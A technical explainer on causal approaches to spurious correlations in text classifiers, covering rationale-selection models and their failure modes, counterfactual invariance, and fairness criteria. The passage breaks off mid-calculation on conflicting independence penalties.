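# Causal methods for ignoring spurious correlations in prediction and rationale selection

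## Spurious correlations, causal graphs and rationales

A classifier learns from labelled examples to predict a label, such as whether a review is positive, from an input, such as the review's text. Training favours any feature of the input that improves predictions on those examples, including features that track the label only because of how the data was gathered. A *spurious correlation* is a dependence between an input feature and the label that does not come from the feature determining the label, and that may change outside the training data. Researchers have developed several families of methods to stop classifiers from relying on spurious correlations. Most use the vocabulary of causal inference, the part of statistics that studies the effect of changing one variable while leaving the others alone. Many also build on a kind of model that selects a short passage from a text and predicts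 the label from that passage alone.

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that predicts from the text of a product review how many "helpful" votes it will get. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" changes the model's prediction. This can happen because books tend to get more positive reviews and book buyers are also more likely to click "helpful", so a positive tone correlates with votes without causing them. Tone is the *nuisance attribute* (Z) here, a property of the input that the analyst says should not affect the prediction. The analyst has to make this choice for each application because, as Veitch and colleagues point out, using a film's genre to predict a reviewer's sentiment may be reasonable in one and not in another.

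*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes the usual image example, in which a neural network trained to tell cows from camels associated cows with green pasture and failed on pictures of cows on sandy beaches. Both examples involve *distribution shift*, a difference between the probability distribution of the training data and that of the data the model is used on. This happens, for instance, when a shop moves from selling books to selling shoes. Testing on held-out examples from the original source will not reveal the problem, because the cows in those pictures are also on grass.

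### Causal graphs

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from A to B wherever A directly influences B. An *intervention* sets a variable's value regardless of what normally determines it. Rewriting a review to change its tone is an intervention on tone, because the product and the buyer stay the same. Sorting existing reviews by tone is only a selection, and the positive reviews will include more books than the negative ones. Statisticians write do(Z = z) for an intervention that sets Z to z, to distinguish it from selecting cases where Z already equals z. In the shop, where Z is tone, the average number of votes among positive reviews would exceed the average under do(Z = positive) even if tone had no effect on votes.

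*Potential outcomes* express the same idea for a single case. X(z) is the text that would have existed if the nuisance attribute had been z and everything else had stayed the same. Each review has an X(positive) and an X(negative), but the data contain only one. Counterfactual invariance, the subject of the next section, requires a classifier to make the same prediction for both.

Two variables can be associated without either influencing the other, through confounding or selection. *Confounding* is an unobserved common cause, such as the product type that influences both tone and votes. *Selection* is a filter on which cases enter the data. Veitch and colleagues imagine a dataset restricted to films with at least 100 reviews. Most romantic comedies get that many, but horror films do only if they are excellent. If there are 100 films of each genre, half of each excellent, and the filter admits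 every romantic comedy and every excellent horror film, the dataset holds 100 romantic comedies, half of them excellent, and 50 horror films, all excellent. Genre then predicts quality in the dataset, although it did not among the original 200 films.

The review count in that example is a *collider*, a node that two arrows point into (genre → count ← quality). Two independent causes of a collider become dependent when the analyst looks only at cases where the collider has a given value. A collider can also be part of the text, such as the mention of an actor. If Adam Sandler tends to appear in good comedies and in bad films of other genres, then genre and rating are correlated among reviews that mention him.

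*D-separation* is the rule for reading such dependences off a graph. Take two variables A and B and a set C of variables with known values, and trace every path between A and B, whichever way its arrows point. A node o blocks a path in either of two cases:

- the arrows form a chain (→ o →) or a fork (← o →) at o, and o belongs to C;
- the arrows form a collider (→ o ←) at o, and neither o nor anything downstream of it belongs to C.

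If every path between A and B contains a blocking node, C d-separates A from B, and the graph guarantees that A and B are independent given C. For instance, knowing the product type blocks the fork between tone and votes, while knowing the review count opens the path between genre and quality.

Text can influence its label, or the label can influence the text. Readers vote on a review after reading it, so predicting votes from the text is prediction in the *causal direction*. Veitch and colleagues treat a reviewer's star rating as an influence on what the reviewer writes, so predicting the rating from the text is prediction in the *anti-causal direction*.

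### Models that select before they predict

Much of the work on spurious correlations in text concerns a model that *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced for a different purpose. The goal was for a neural network to justify its predictions by identifying the words responsible, without those words being marked in the training data.

The model has two parts. A *selector* (their "generator") reads the whole text and outputs a *mask* M, a string of zeros and ones with one digit per word. The words with a one form the *rationale*, written M ⊙ X, and the rest form its *complement*. A *predictor* (their "encoder") predicts the label from the rationale alone. In the simpler version, the selector computes a probability for each word and draws each digit separately. In the other version, each digit also depends on the digits before it, which makes it easier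 to select whole phrases.

Both parts train together on one cost. For a text x with target y and a mask m of l digits, the cost is

‖predictor(m ⊙ x) − y‖² + λ₁ Σₜ mₜ + λ₂ Σₜ |mₜ − mₜ₋₁|.

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalizes each selected word, and the third penalizes each switch between selected and unselected words, so ten consecutive words incur a smaller penalty than ten scattered ones. Most later models, including the one in *Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), replace the second term with a penalty for deviating from a target share of selected words, such as 10%.

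A choice between zero and one is not differentiable, so ordinary gradient descent cannot adjust the selector. Lei and colleagues instead sample a few masks for each text, compute the loss for each, and average loss(m) · ∇ log p(m | x), where p(m | x) is the selector's probability for that mask. Stepping against this average makes low-loss masks more probable and high-loss masks less probable. The predictor is trained by ordinary gradient descent on the same sampled rationales. Many later methods use the Gumbel-softmax, a smooth approximation to a random draw that lets gradients reach the selector.

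The design is attractive because unselected words never reach the predictor, a property that Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, call "certification of exclusion". Readers therefore know which words the predictor used, but those words may not be the right ones. This was already a concern with the first dataset, about 1.5 million reviews that Lei and colleagues used from the website BeerAdvocate. Its users score a beer's appearance, smell, palate and taste, and also give an overall score. The scores correlate at 63.5% on average, and taste and overall score at 79.1%. Lei and colleagues expected this to confuse the model, so they trained on subsets of 80,000 to 90,000 reviews in which one score was hard to predict from the other four. Their rationales were good, with 80 to 96% of selected words falling in sentences about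 the right aspect, but they had already reduced the spurious correlation by choosing which reviews to train on.

### Mutual information and the beer example

The entropy of a variable Y, H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), measures uncertainty about Y in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The conditional entropy H(Y | A) is the average uncertainty that remains about Y once A is known. The *mutual information* I(Y; A) = H(Y) − H(Y | A) is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y from knowing A.

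The standard criterion for rationales is *maximum mutual information* (MMI), which selects, among all masks that are short and unbroken enough, the one that maximises I(Y; M ⊙ X). Joint training approximates this when the prediction error is the cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to the true label. Cross-entropy equals H(Y | M ⊙ X) plus a term that measures how far the predictor's probabilities are from the true ones, which is zero for a perfect predictor. Since H(Y) is fixed by the data, minimising the loss over both parts of the model maximises the mutual information, provided the predictor is flexible enough and the optimisation finds the global minimum.

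Mutual information measures association and is indifferent to where the association comes from. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*, show this with a small model of the beer reviews. Let U be the quality of the brand, which nobody records, S the comment on smell, T the comment on taste, and Y the smell label. Each is either 1 (good) or 0 (bad), and the graph is

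T ← U → S → Y.

Half of all brands are good. Each comment agrees with the brand's quality 90% of the time, and the label agrees with the smell comment 90% of the time. Only S influences Y, but T is connected to Y through the fork at U.

How much does a favourable taste comment reveal about the smell label? Good and bad are equally likely for every variable, so Bayes' rule gives P(U = 1 | T = 1) = 0.9. The smell comment depends on taste only through the brand:

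P(S = 1 | T = 1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

The label depends on taste only through the smell comment:

P(Y = 1 | T = 1) = 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756.

A model that reads only about taste thus gets the smell label right in about three cases out of four. Because the example is symmetric between good and bad, the information in bits is 1 minus the entropy of a coin with the given bias.

| Text passed to the predictor | Labels predicted correctly | Uncertainty left (bits) | Information about the label (bits) |
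|---|---|---|---|
| none, or irrelevant words | 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
| taste comment | 75.6% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| smell comment | 90% | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| both comments | 90% | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The last row follows from d-separation. S blocks the only path between T and Y, so once the predictor has the smell comment, the taste comment adds no information and only makes the rationale longer. Here the criterion ranks the right answer first. *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (Liu, Deng et al., 2024) argues that this is usually the case, because any information a spurious feature carries about the label must come through the causal text, so the feature can hardly be more informative than that text.

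That argument depends on the graph. Chang and colleagues draw a different graph for the same kind of review, in which the smell score influences the reviewer's overall summary, and the palate comment depends on both the smell comment and the summary. With probabilities again set at 0.9, all three passages predict the smell score equally well, so MMI does not favor the comment on smell.

The choice of causal graph for the beer data is open to dispute. Liu and colleagues (2023) assume that annotators assign the label after reading the text, as they do for many datasets. On BeerAdvocate, though, reviewers score the beers themselves, so their experience of the smell plausibly affects both the comment and the score. If so, the comment no longer blocks every path between taste and label. The figures 0.53 and 0.20 are best read as an illustration of the mechanism, not as estimates for real reviews.

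### Why training can still settle on taste

Even where the smell comment is the best choice, gradient descent may not find it. In the example, a selector that starts out picking irrelevant words has a loss of 1 bit. Moving to the taste comment lowers the loss to 0.80, and moving to the smell comment lowers it to 0.47. Gradient descent can therefore lead to either comment, depending on where the selector starts and how far away each one is. Liu and colleagues make this point in their 2024 paper in terms of noise, spurious and causal features.

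Once the selector has settled on taste comments, it may get stuck there. By then the predictor has learned to use taste comments and has never received a smell comment. If the selector switches to a smell comment, a predictor that assigns 50% probability to each label on unfamiliar text has a loss of 1 bit, compared with 0.80 for taste. The update therefore pushes the selector back to taste, and the predictor is trained further on taste comments. A predictor trained on smell comments would reach 0.47, but no such predictor exists at that point in training. Yu and colleagues named this problem *interlocking* in 2021. They compare it to a game in which the selector and predictor both do best by settling on the better sentence, but neither gains by switching alone once both have settled on the worse one.

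They also prove that, in general, if the predictor adapts fully to each selection policy, the loss is a concave function of the policy. This is because the expected loss for any fixed predictor is linear in the selection probabilities, and the minimum of many linear functions is concave. A concave function can have a local minimum at each end of its range, which makes the trap possible but not inevitable. In the beer example, a predictor with unlimited capacity that retrained completely after every change would have a loss of 0.47p + 0.80(1 − p), where p is the probability that the selector picks smell. This loss falls steadily as p increases, so the selector would move towards smell. The selector can get trapped when the predictor lags behind it or is too limited to handle both kinds of comment well.

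The 2021 paper tests how often this happens in practice on beer reviews, using the original design restricted to selecting one sentence. In one experiment, the predictor was first trained only on the opening sentence of each review, which usually describes appearance. With smell as the target, the selector later chose the opening sentence in 14.5% of test reviews after 10 epochs (passes through the data) of this pre-training, and in 80.5% after 20. With palate as the target, the figures were 63.9% and 100%. The true rationale is in the opening sentence in at most 0.5% of these reviews.

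A second experiment introduced a spurious correlation by adding a comma or a full stop at the start of the review, which matched the label a set share of the time. When the match was 70%, the selector trained on smell chose the sentence with the added mark in 12.6% of reviews. When the match was 80%, it chose that sentence in 99.9% of reviews, although the true rationale predicts the label better than the mark does. Adding a second predictor, which receives the whole text weighted by the selector's probabilities, reduced this share from 99.9% to 29.8%. The second predictor did not help in the worst case of the first experiment, where the selector still chose the opening sentence 97% of the time.

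These artificial conditions were designed to provoke the failure, but milder signs of it also appeared in training on ordinary reviews. When the target was palate, the selector picked comments on smell in more than 20% of reviews during the first six epochs.

### Degeneration

Because the selector reads the entire text, it can also achieve a low loss by predicting the label itself and encoding it in its choice of words. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) call this *degeneration* in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*. In their example, the selector keeps only the first word of the text when the label is 0 and only the last word when the label is 1. The predictor can then get the label from the word's position and ignore its meaning. The rationale is as short as possible and the predictions are accurate, but the selected word explains nothing. In a less clear-cut case from real data, a negative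 review of a beer's appearance, the original model selected "really cloudy lots", "yellow", "no" and "no", but left out "pretty gross".

In the beer example, a selector can predict the label from the smell comment with 90% accuracy and encode its prediction in the position of a single selected word. That word then carries the full 0.53 bits. This rationale scores the same under MMI as one that selects the smell comment itself, and it incurs a smaller length penalty. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) makes the point more generally, stating that in classification without label noise, a selector can encode the label by keeping at most one feature per example. If there are at least as many features as classes and the penalty grows with the number of selected features, a single-feature code is the preferred solution. The 2016 model predicted numerical scores, and Yu and colleagues suggest that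 such tasks give the selector richer feedback and make these codes less likely to arise than in classification.

The problem also occurs with images. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) discusses a selector for digit images that encoded its own prediction of the digit in the pattern of pixels it selected. The paper calls it *label leakage* when a mask carries information about the label, and *feature leakage* when a mask carries information about the values of features left out. *Hide&Seek* (2026) constructs a simple example of feature leakage, in which a selector that should always keep a certain feature drops it whenever its value falls in a particular range, so its absence reveals the range. Certifying that unselected words do not enter the predictor directly does not prevent leakage, because those words still influence the mask, and the mask reaches the predictor.

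Degeneration can arise without any spurious correlation in the original data. Suppose hyphens are equally common in positive and negative reviews, but the selector keeps a hyphen only when the review is negative. A hyphen in a rationale then perfectly predicts a negative label. This is selection as defined above, except that the filter acts on words instead of whole reviews. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, describe the effect as a sampling bias that the selector can introduce even into clean datasets.

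When rationale selection degenerates, the informative words stay in the complement. Yu and colleagues therefore add a condition called comprehensiveness, which requires the complement to leave clearly more uncertainty about the label than the rationale does. They train a third network to predict the label from the complement, and train the selector to make those predictions fail.

Liu and colleagues go further in their 2023 paper by treating degeneration itself as a spurious correlation. A digit of the mask depends on the text, and the label depends on the smell comment within that text, so the graph contains the fork M ← S → Y. Knowing S blocks both this path and the path from the taste comment through the brand. A test of whether anything outside the rationale still gives information about the label once the rationale is known could therefore, in principle, address both failures.

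## Counterfactual invariance and the independence patterns it implies

Developers often check a text classifier by editing an input and seeing whether the prediction moves. In a sentiment classifier, replacing "tasty Mexican food" with "tasty Indian food" should change nothing. Veitch and colleagues call such checks *stress tests*. They treat the original and the edited copy as a sample of a pair of potential outcomes, X(z) and X(z′). Their definition extends the requirement from the edited pairs to all pairs. *Counterfactual invariance* to Z means that, whichever two values z and z′ of the nuisance attribute one compares, the predictor f satisfies

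f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) almost everywhere.

"Almost everywhere" means that any exceptions have a total probability of zero. The condition applies to each text separately. If a more positive tone raises the prediction for half of the reviews and lowers it by the same amount for the other half, the classifier is not invariant, even though its average prediction stays the same.

A stress test covers only the edits someone thought of, and changing the tone of a whole document is hard to automate. Ordinary datasets contain only one text from each counterfactual pair, so nobody can use them to check counterfactual invariance directly. Veitch and colleagues therefore look for a consequence of invariance that can be observed in ordinary data, provided the data record Z or a proxy for it, such as star rating for tone. The consequence depends on the causal graph.

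### Two graphs and three parts of a text

A complete graph for a product review would need nodes for topic, writing quality, tone and much else. Veitch and colleagues avoid this by dividing the text X only according to its causal relations with Z and with the label Y:

- the *Z-free part*, which Z does not influence;
- the *label-free part*, which has no causal link with the label;
- the *shared part*, which Z influences and which also has a causal link with the label.

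In the helpfulness example, Z is tone and Y is the number of helpful votes. The graph for this causal direction is

Z → shared part → Y ← Z-free part, with Z → label-free part.

Cheerful adjectives that readers ignore when they vote belong to the label-free part. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which readers find helpful, so length and detail belong to the shared part. Practical advice that the reviewer would have given in any mood belongs to the Z-free part.

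In the film example, Z is the genre and Y is the reviewer's star rating. The graph for this anti-causal direction is

Z-free part ← Y → shared part ← Z → label-free part.

A word like "boring" may express a low rating in any genre and so belong to the Z-free part, while "spaceship" reflects only the genre. The mention of Adam Sandler, the collider from the previous section, is in the shared part. Both graphs also have a dashed line between Z and Y for any non-causal association, whether from confounding or selection.

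The Z-free part can be a more general property of the text than a list of words. Veitch and colleagues prove that, when Z is discrete, one can always define a quantity computed from the text such that f is invariant exactly when its output depends only on that quantity. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives an example in which Z adds either zero or two to a number X. Z can change the number but not whether it is odd or even, so a predictor that uses only this property is invariant.

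One more definition is needed for the theorem. Write A ⊥ B | C for "A is independent of B given C". The association between Z and Y is *purely spurious* if

Y ⊥ X | Z-free part, Z.

Once Z and the Z-free part are known, in other words, the rest of the text adds no information about the label.

### Reading the patterns off the graphs

An invariant predictor uses only the Z-free part, so if that part is independent of Z, the prediction is too. The theorem then follows from applying the rules of d-separation to the paths between the Z-free part and Z.

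In the anti-causal graph, a single arrow touches the Z-free part, and it comes from Y. Every path to Z therefore passes through Y, which has an arrow leading out of it along that path and so cannot be a collider there. Knowing Y blocks all of these paths, which gives

f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

This holds whether the dashed line stands for confounding, selection or both. Independence without conditioning on the verdict generally fails. In the film dataset described earlier, half of the 100 romantic comedies and all 50 horror films were excellent. Suppose an invariant classifier recognises the reviewer's verdict 90% of the time in either genre. It will predict "excellent" for 50% of the romantic comedies and 90% of the horror films, so its predictions depend on genre. Among the excellent films alone, it predicts "excellent" for 90% in both genres.

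In the causal direction, the arrow runs from the Z-free part into Y. With confounding and no selection, two paths lead to Z:

Z-free part → Y ← product type → Z

Z-free part → Y ← shared part ← Z

Y is a collider on both, so both are blocked as long as the analyst does not condition on Y. The pattern is therefore plain independence,

f(X) ⊥ Z,

and here it is the conditional version that generally fails. Suppose half of all reviews are about books and half about clothing, with every book review positive and every clothing review negative. Half of each kind contain practical advice, and readers mark a review as helpful if it contains advice or is about a book. A classifier that detects advice is invariant to tone, and its output is independent of tone. Among the helpful reviews, however, all of the negative ones contain advice, compared with half of the positive ones. Requiring independence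 within each label would rule out this classifier.

Selection without confounding produces a different path. If cases enter the dataset depending on both Y and Z, and S marks the cases that got in, the graph contains

Z-free part → Y → S ← Z.

S is a collider, and every case in the data has S = 1, so this path is open. Conditioning on Y closes it, because Y is the middle of a chain on this path. But conditioning on Y also opens the path through the shared part, where Y is a collider. The theorem therefore also assumes that the association is purely spurious, which removes the link between the shared part and Y. Under that assumption, the pattern is again f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

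*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) applies this conditional pattern to clinical notes from several sources. In one example, a classifier detects mentions of substance abuse in notes from two sites, one of which has deliberately sampled notes so that such mentions are common. The classifier can learn to recognise that site's writing habits and then overestimate substance abuse there once the site returns to ordinary sampling.

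With both confounding and selection in the causal direction, the graph guarantees neither independence pattern. Selection already opens the collider at Y because S is downstream of Y, and conditioning on Y also opens it.

Both graphs also assume that nothing else connects the Z-free part with Z. This is doubtful even in the bookshop example, because product type surely affects both what a review discusses and its tone. A classifier that uses only the topic could then be invariant to tone even though its predictions correlate with tone. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing independence here discards more information than necessary.

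Fawkes and Evans prove a more general result that can handle this. A set of variables C is a *valid adjustment set* if comparing cases with equal values of C, and then averaging over C, gives the true effect of Z on the prediction. An invariant predictor satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z | C for every such set. The proof compares two groups of cases with the same C, one with Z = z and the other with Z = z′. Because C is a valid adjustment set, changing Z to z′ in the first group would give its predictions the same distribution as the second group's. But f is invariant, so this change would not alter any prediction in the first group. The two groups must therefore already have the same distribution of predictions.

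In the bookshop, an analyst who has recorded the product type could thus require independence within each type. The result gives the same patterns as before for the original two graphs, with C empty in the confounded causal case and C = Y in the anti-causal case. It also does not require Z to be discrete.

### The same conditions in research on fairness

When Z is a protected attribute such as sex or race, counterfactual invariance coincides with *counterfactual fairness*, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) introduced in a paper of that name. It requires that a person would have received the same prediction if the attribute had been different. In fairness research, plain independence, f(X) ⊥ Z, is called *demographic parity* and means that every group receives positive predictions at the same rate. The conditional pattern, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, is called *equalised odds* and means that the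 rates are equal among people with the same true outcome.

A predictor can usually satisfy only one of demographic parity and equalised odds, and researchers have long argued over which to prefer. The theorem ties the choice to the causal graph. Counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in the causal direction with confounding, and equalised odds in the anti-causal direction or under purely spurious selection. Veitch and colleagues leave open whether choosing this way is ethically sound.

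*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) adds a third criterion, *calibration*, which requires Y ⊥ Z | f(X), so that people with the same prediction have the same outcome rates in every group. The paper's experiment uses a standard income dataset with a simulated protected attribute and three simulated biases. In each case, the predictor averaged the predictions for the two possible values of the attribute. The table shows how far the predictor was from meeting each criterion, with zero meaning that it met the criterion exactly.

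| Simulated bias | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the recorded label | −0.0005 | 0.0906 | −0.8158 |
| Selection on the label | 0.1321 | −0.0021 | 0.2225 |
| Selection on the input features | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

The same method of building a fair predictor came close to satisfying a different fairness criterion on each of the three datasets. An auditor who applied demographic parity to all three would have objected to the predictor on two of them.

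The fairness literature also shows that the phrase "all else fixed" can be ambiguous. Anthis and Veitch discuss a hypothetical Black defendant and ask what it would mean for him to have been White. The counterfactual might change only his parents, or also his neighbourhood and schooling. Reviews have a milder version of this problem, because the same buyer writing in a negative tone might also have written a shorter review. If so, length belongs to the shared part rather than the Z-free part, but this cannot be determined from the data.

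Because invariance implies the pattern, a violation of the pattern is evidence against invariance. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) applies this reasoning to university admissions. It proves that, without confounding, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. A statistical test that rejects parity therefore also rejects counterfactual fairness, but passing the test is much weaker evidence that admissions are counterfactually fair.

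### Independence without invariance

An example from a proof by Fawkes and Evans shows how weak the independence condition is. Let Z and N be independent fair coins, and let X be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match (X = Z xor N). The predictor outputs X. The four rows below are equally likely.

| Z | N | Prediction f(X) = X | Prediction if Z had been the other value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
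| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The prediction is 1 half the time when Z = 0 and half the time when Z = 1, so it is independent of Z. Yet changing Z flips the prediction in every row. If the label is a third independent coin flip, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y also holds.

It is easy to imagine a milder, less contrived version of this example. Let N be the product type, and suppose that a positive tone raises the prediction for books and lowers it for shoes, so that the two effects cancel in the dataset as a whole. An analyst can find the problem by checking books and shoes separately, but only if they have recorded the product type.

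Suppose that Z is assigned at random and the prediction is 0 or 1. Fawkes and Evans point out that each case must then be one of four types: its prediction is always 0, always 1, equal to Z, or the opposite of Z. If half of the predictions are 1 in both groups, the following mixtures of types all fit the data equally well.

| Always 0 | Always 1 | Equal to Z | Opposite of Z | Predictions that flip |
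|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The last mixture is the xor example. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independences bounds how often predictions flip, but the overall rate of positive predictions can. If a classifier outputs 1 for only 10% of cases in each group, at most 20% of its predictions can flip, because every flip is to or from a 1. When positive and negative predictions are equally common, the bound is 100%, so it rules nothing out.

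The first mixture is the only invariant one in a continuous range. More generally, among models with discrete variables that satisfy the independences, the invariant ones have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from a continuous distribution would have probability zero of being invariant. Fawkes and Evans also show that, for almost all discrete models, the only invariant predictors are those that ignore every variable Z influences. If Z influences all the variables, only constant predictors are invariant.

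How much this result limits text predictors depends on whether a review is treated as one variable or many. If the whole review is a single variable and tone influences it, only constant predictors are invariant, apart from rare exceptions like the odd-or-even example. If the review consists of many variables and tone doesn't affect some of them, useful invariant predictors can exist. Veitch and colleagues created such a case artificially by letting Z change only the spelling of "the" and "and". Real tone affects much more of a text, so the claim that a review has a part that is unaffected by Z and useful for prediction is an assumption about how people write.

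### A dispute over faithfulness

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, defended the converse of the theorem by arguing that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are essentially equivalent. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replied that their proof treats a mathematical construct, estimated from a predictor, as if it were a real cause of the data.

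In Silva's counterexample, each person has two continuous potential scores, one for each value of the protected attribute, and the two follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The predictor is the person's actual score, standardised within their group. Its distribution is the same in both groups whatever ρ is, so demographic parity holds. Someone who scored one standard deviation above their group's average would, with the other value of the attribute, have a standardised score of ρ on average. Every prediction stays the same if ρ = 1, but at ρ = 0 the counterfactual prediction is unrelated to the actual one. Only one of a person's two scores is ever observed, so even a randomised experiment could not determine ρ.

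Anthis and Veitch state their results as equivalences under an assumption called *faithfulness*, which is that variables are independent only where the graph requires it, never because separate effects happen to cancel exactly. This assumption is reasonable for a predictor that turns out to be independent of Z without being designed to be, since exact cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence. The measure-zero result of Fawkes and Evans does not contradict this, because it concerns models in which that coincidence has already happened and independence holds even though the graph allows Z to affect the outcome.

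Training a predictor to be independent of Z undermines the assumption, because the optimiser searches for settings at which the dependence disappears, and cancellation can produce them. Silva illustrates this with a linear predictor that combines the protected attribute A and a feature X, where X = A + ε and ε is noise. The predictor X − A achieves parity because the direct effect of A cancels its effect through X. Parity alone would not make this predictor counterfactually fair. It is fair here because it equals ε, and the equation assumes that each person's ε would be the same in either group.

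In their original paper, Veitch and colleagues acknowledge the gap and mention two more sources of it. The training data may lack some values of Z, or the graph may omit a common cause of Z and the text that masks the effect of Z. They regard the independence pattern as the closest available substitute for invariance in observational data. Their experiments test whether training on this pattern makes predictions more stable under actual edits.

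### What independence guarantees, and what would close the gap

The patterns do guarantee a weaker property that Fawkes and Evans call *distributional invariance*, under which an intervention on Z may change individual predictions but not their distribution. If C is a valid adjustment set, f(X) ⊥ Z | C is equivalent to distributional invariance among cases with the same C. In the film example, changing the genre behind all the four-star reviews would leave the share of positive predictions among them unchanged, although predictions for individual reviews might change. This may be enough for someone who cares about error rates over many reviews, but not for a person who wants to know whether their own application would have fared differently.

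In *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues (2022) look for a condition that is both sufficient and observable. Let W be the other variables known about each case. They require the prediction to be independent of both Z and W given an adjustment set C, and they assume that each noise term can be worked out from the observed variables. Then, among cases with the same W, the distribution of predictions is the same under every intervention on Z.

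The xor predictor fails this stricter test, because its output depends on X even when Z does not reveal it. The test is very restrictive, though. If a deterministic predictor reads only Z, W and C, and its output is independent of Z and W given C, then its output can depend only on C. Fully enforcing the condition is therefore close to the simplest remedy, which is to use only variables that Z does not influence. In practice, Quinzan and colleagues trade the condition off against accuracy. In their simulations with known counterfactuals, predictions changed less under intervention when the dependence was weaker.

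Other work restricts how individual cases can respond. Even a randomised experiment generally does not determine counterfactual values, as *Learning Counterfactual Outcomes Under Rank Preservation* (2025) explains, so an extra assumption is needed. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) reviews methods that rely on constraints such as monotonicity. In a common version of monotonicity, a variable rises with its noise term whatever the value of Z. The xor example violates this, because X rises with N when Z = 0 and falls with N when Z = 1.

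If predictions kept their rank order when Z changed, equal distributions would imply equal predictions. In Silva's example, this assumption corresponds to ρ = 1. It is easy to interpret for a test score but harder to justify for a text classifier, where the effect of a changed tone can depend on everything else in the review.

Another option is to collect more kinds of data. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) proves that observational data and two auxiliary environments can determine every counterfactual in a causal model, provided the environments satisfy the paper's assumptions. The proof goes through the model's variables in causal order, so to apply it to reviews, someone would first have to separate the text into such variables.

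Researchers can also estimate flips directly by using a model to generate the missing counterfactuals, though the estimate is only as reliable as that model. Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, did this for chest X-rays by generating versions of each image for different ages and sexes. In one experiment, a classifier trained without any deliberately added bias changed its decision on 14.3% of the generated images.

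## Training with an independence penalty, and accuracy under distribution shift

An independence pattern describes a probability distribution, whereas gradient descent needs a number to reduce. Veitch and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the training loss that measures how far a model's predictions are from the required pattern:

loss = cross-entropy + λ · penalty.

The weight λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and independence. The *marginal penalty* targets f(X) ⊥ Z, and the *conditional penalty* targets f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. Z appears only in the penalty, so the analyst needs it for the training examples but not for the texts the model later classifies. *Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (2021) uses the same setup for images, with background type as the extra label.

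### Comparing two sets of predictions

When Z has two values, f(X) ⊥ Z means the predictions have the same distribution in both groups. Equal group averages don't guarantee this. Suppose a classifier assigns a probability of 0.5 to every negative review, 0.1 to half of the positive ones and 0.9 to the other half. Both groups average 0.5, but the predictions still depend on tone.

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares whole distributions. It relies on a *kernel*, a function that scores how similar two predictions are. The Gaussian kernel is

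k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²),

which equals 1 for identical predictions and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. If a and a′ are predictions for two random cases with Z = 0, and b and b′ are predictions for two random cases with Z = 1, then

MMD² = E k(a, a′) + E k(b, b′) − 2 E k(a, b).

The first two terms are the average similarity within each group, and the last is based on the average similarity between groups. If the two distributions are the same, the terms cancel and the MMD is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, an MMD of zero also guarantees that the distributions are the same.

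For the classifier above, σ² = 0.08 gives average similarities of 1 and 0.51 within the groups and 0.37 between them, so MMD² is about 0.77. With σ = 10, the same predictions give an MMD² of about 0.000002, because a kernel that wide is almost flat over the range of the predictions. MMD² is then close to the squared difference between the group averages, divided by σ².

Veitch and colleagues set the bandwidth to 10 and apply the kernel to the logarithms of the predicted probabilities, but even log 0.9 and log 0.1 are only 2.2 apart. If their bandwidth corresponds to σ in the formula above, their penalty mostly compares average log-probabilities and is much less sensitive to other differences between the groups.

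During training, the expectations are estimated by averaging over pairs of examples in the current batch. For the conditional penalty, the program splits the batch by label, computes the MMD between the two Z groups within each label, and adds the results. This requires large batches. Veitch and colleagues used 1,024 examples per batch, in data where the label matched Z 30% of the time, so the two rarer combinations of label and Z had about 154 examples each. A batch of 32 would have about five of each, which is too few for a stable estimate.

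### Why the two penalties conflict

Take data with equal numbers of positive and negative labels, in which 70% of cases with Z = 1 are positive and 30% of cases with Z = 0 are. A classifier detects 90% of the positives and wrongly flags 10% of the negatives, in both groups. It satisfies the conditional pattern exactly. Its rates of positive predictions are

Z = 1: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

Z = 0: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34,

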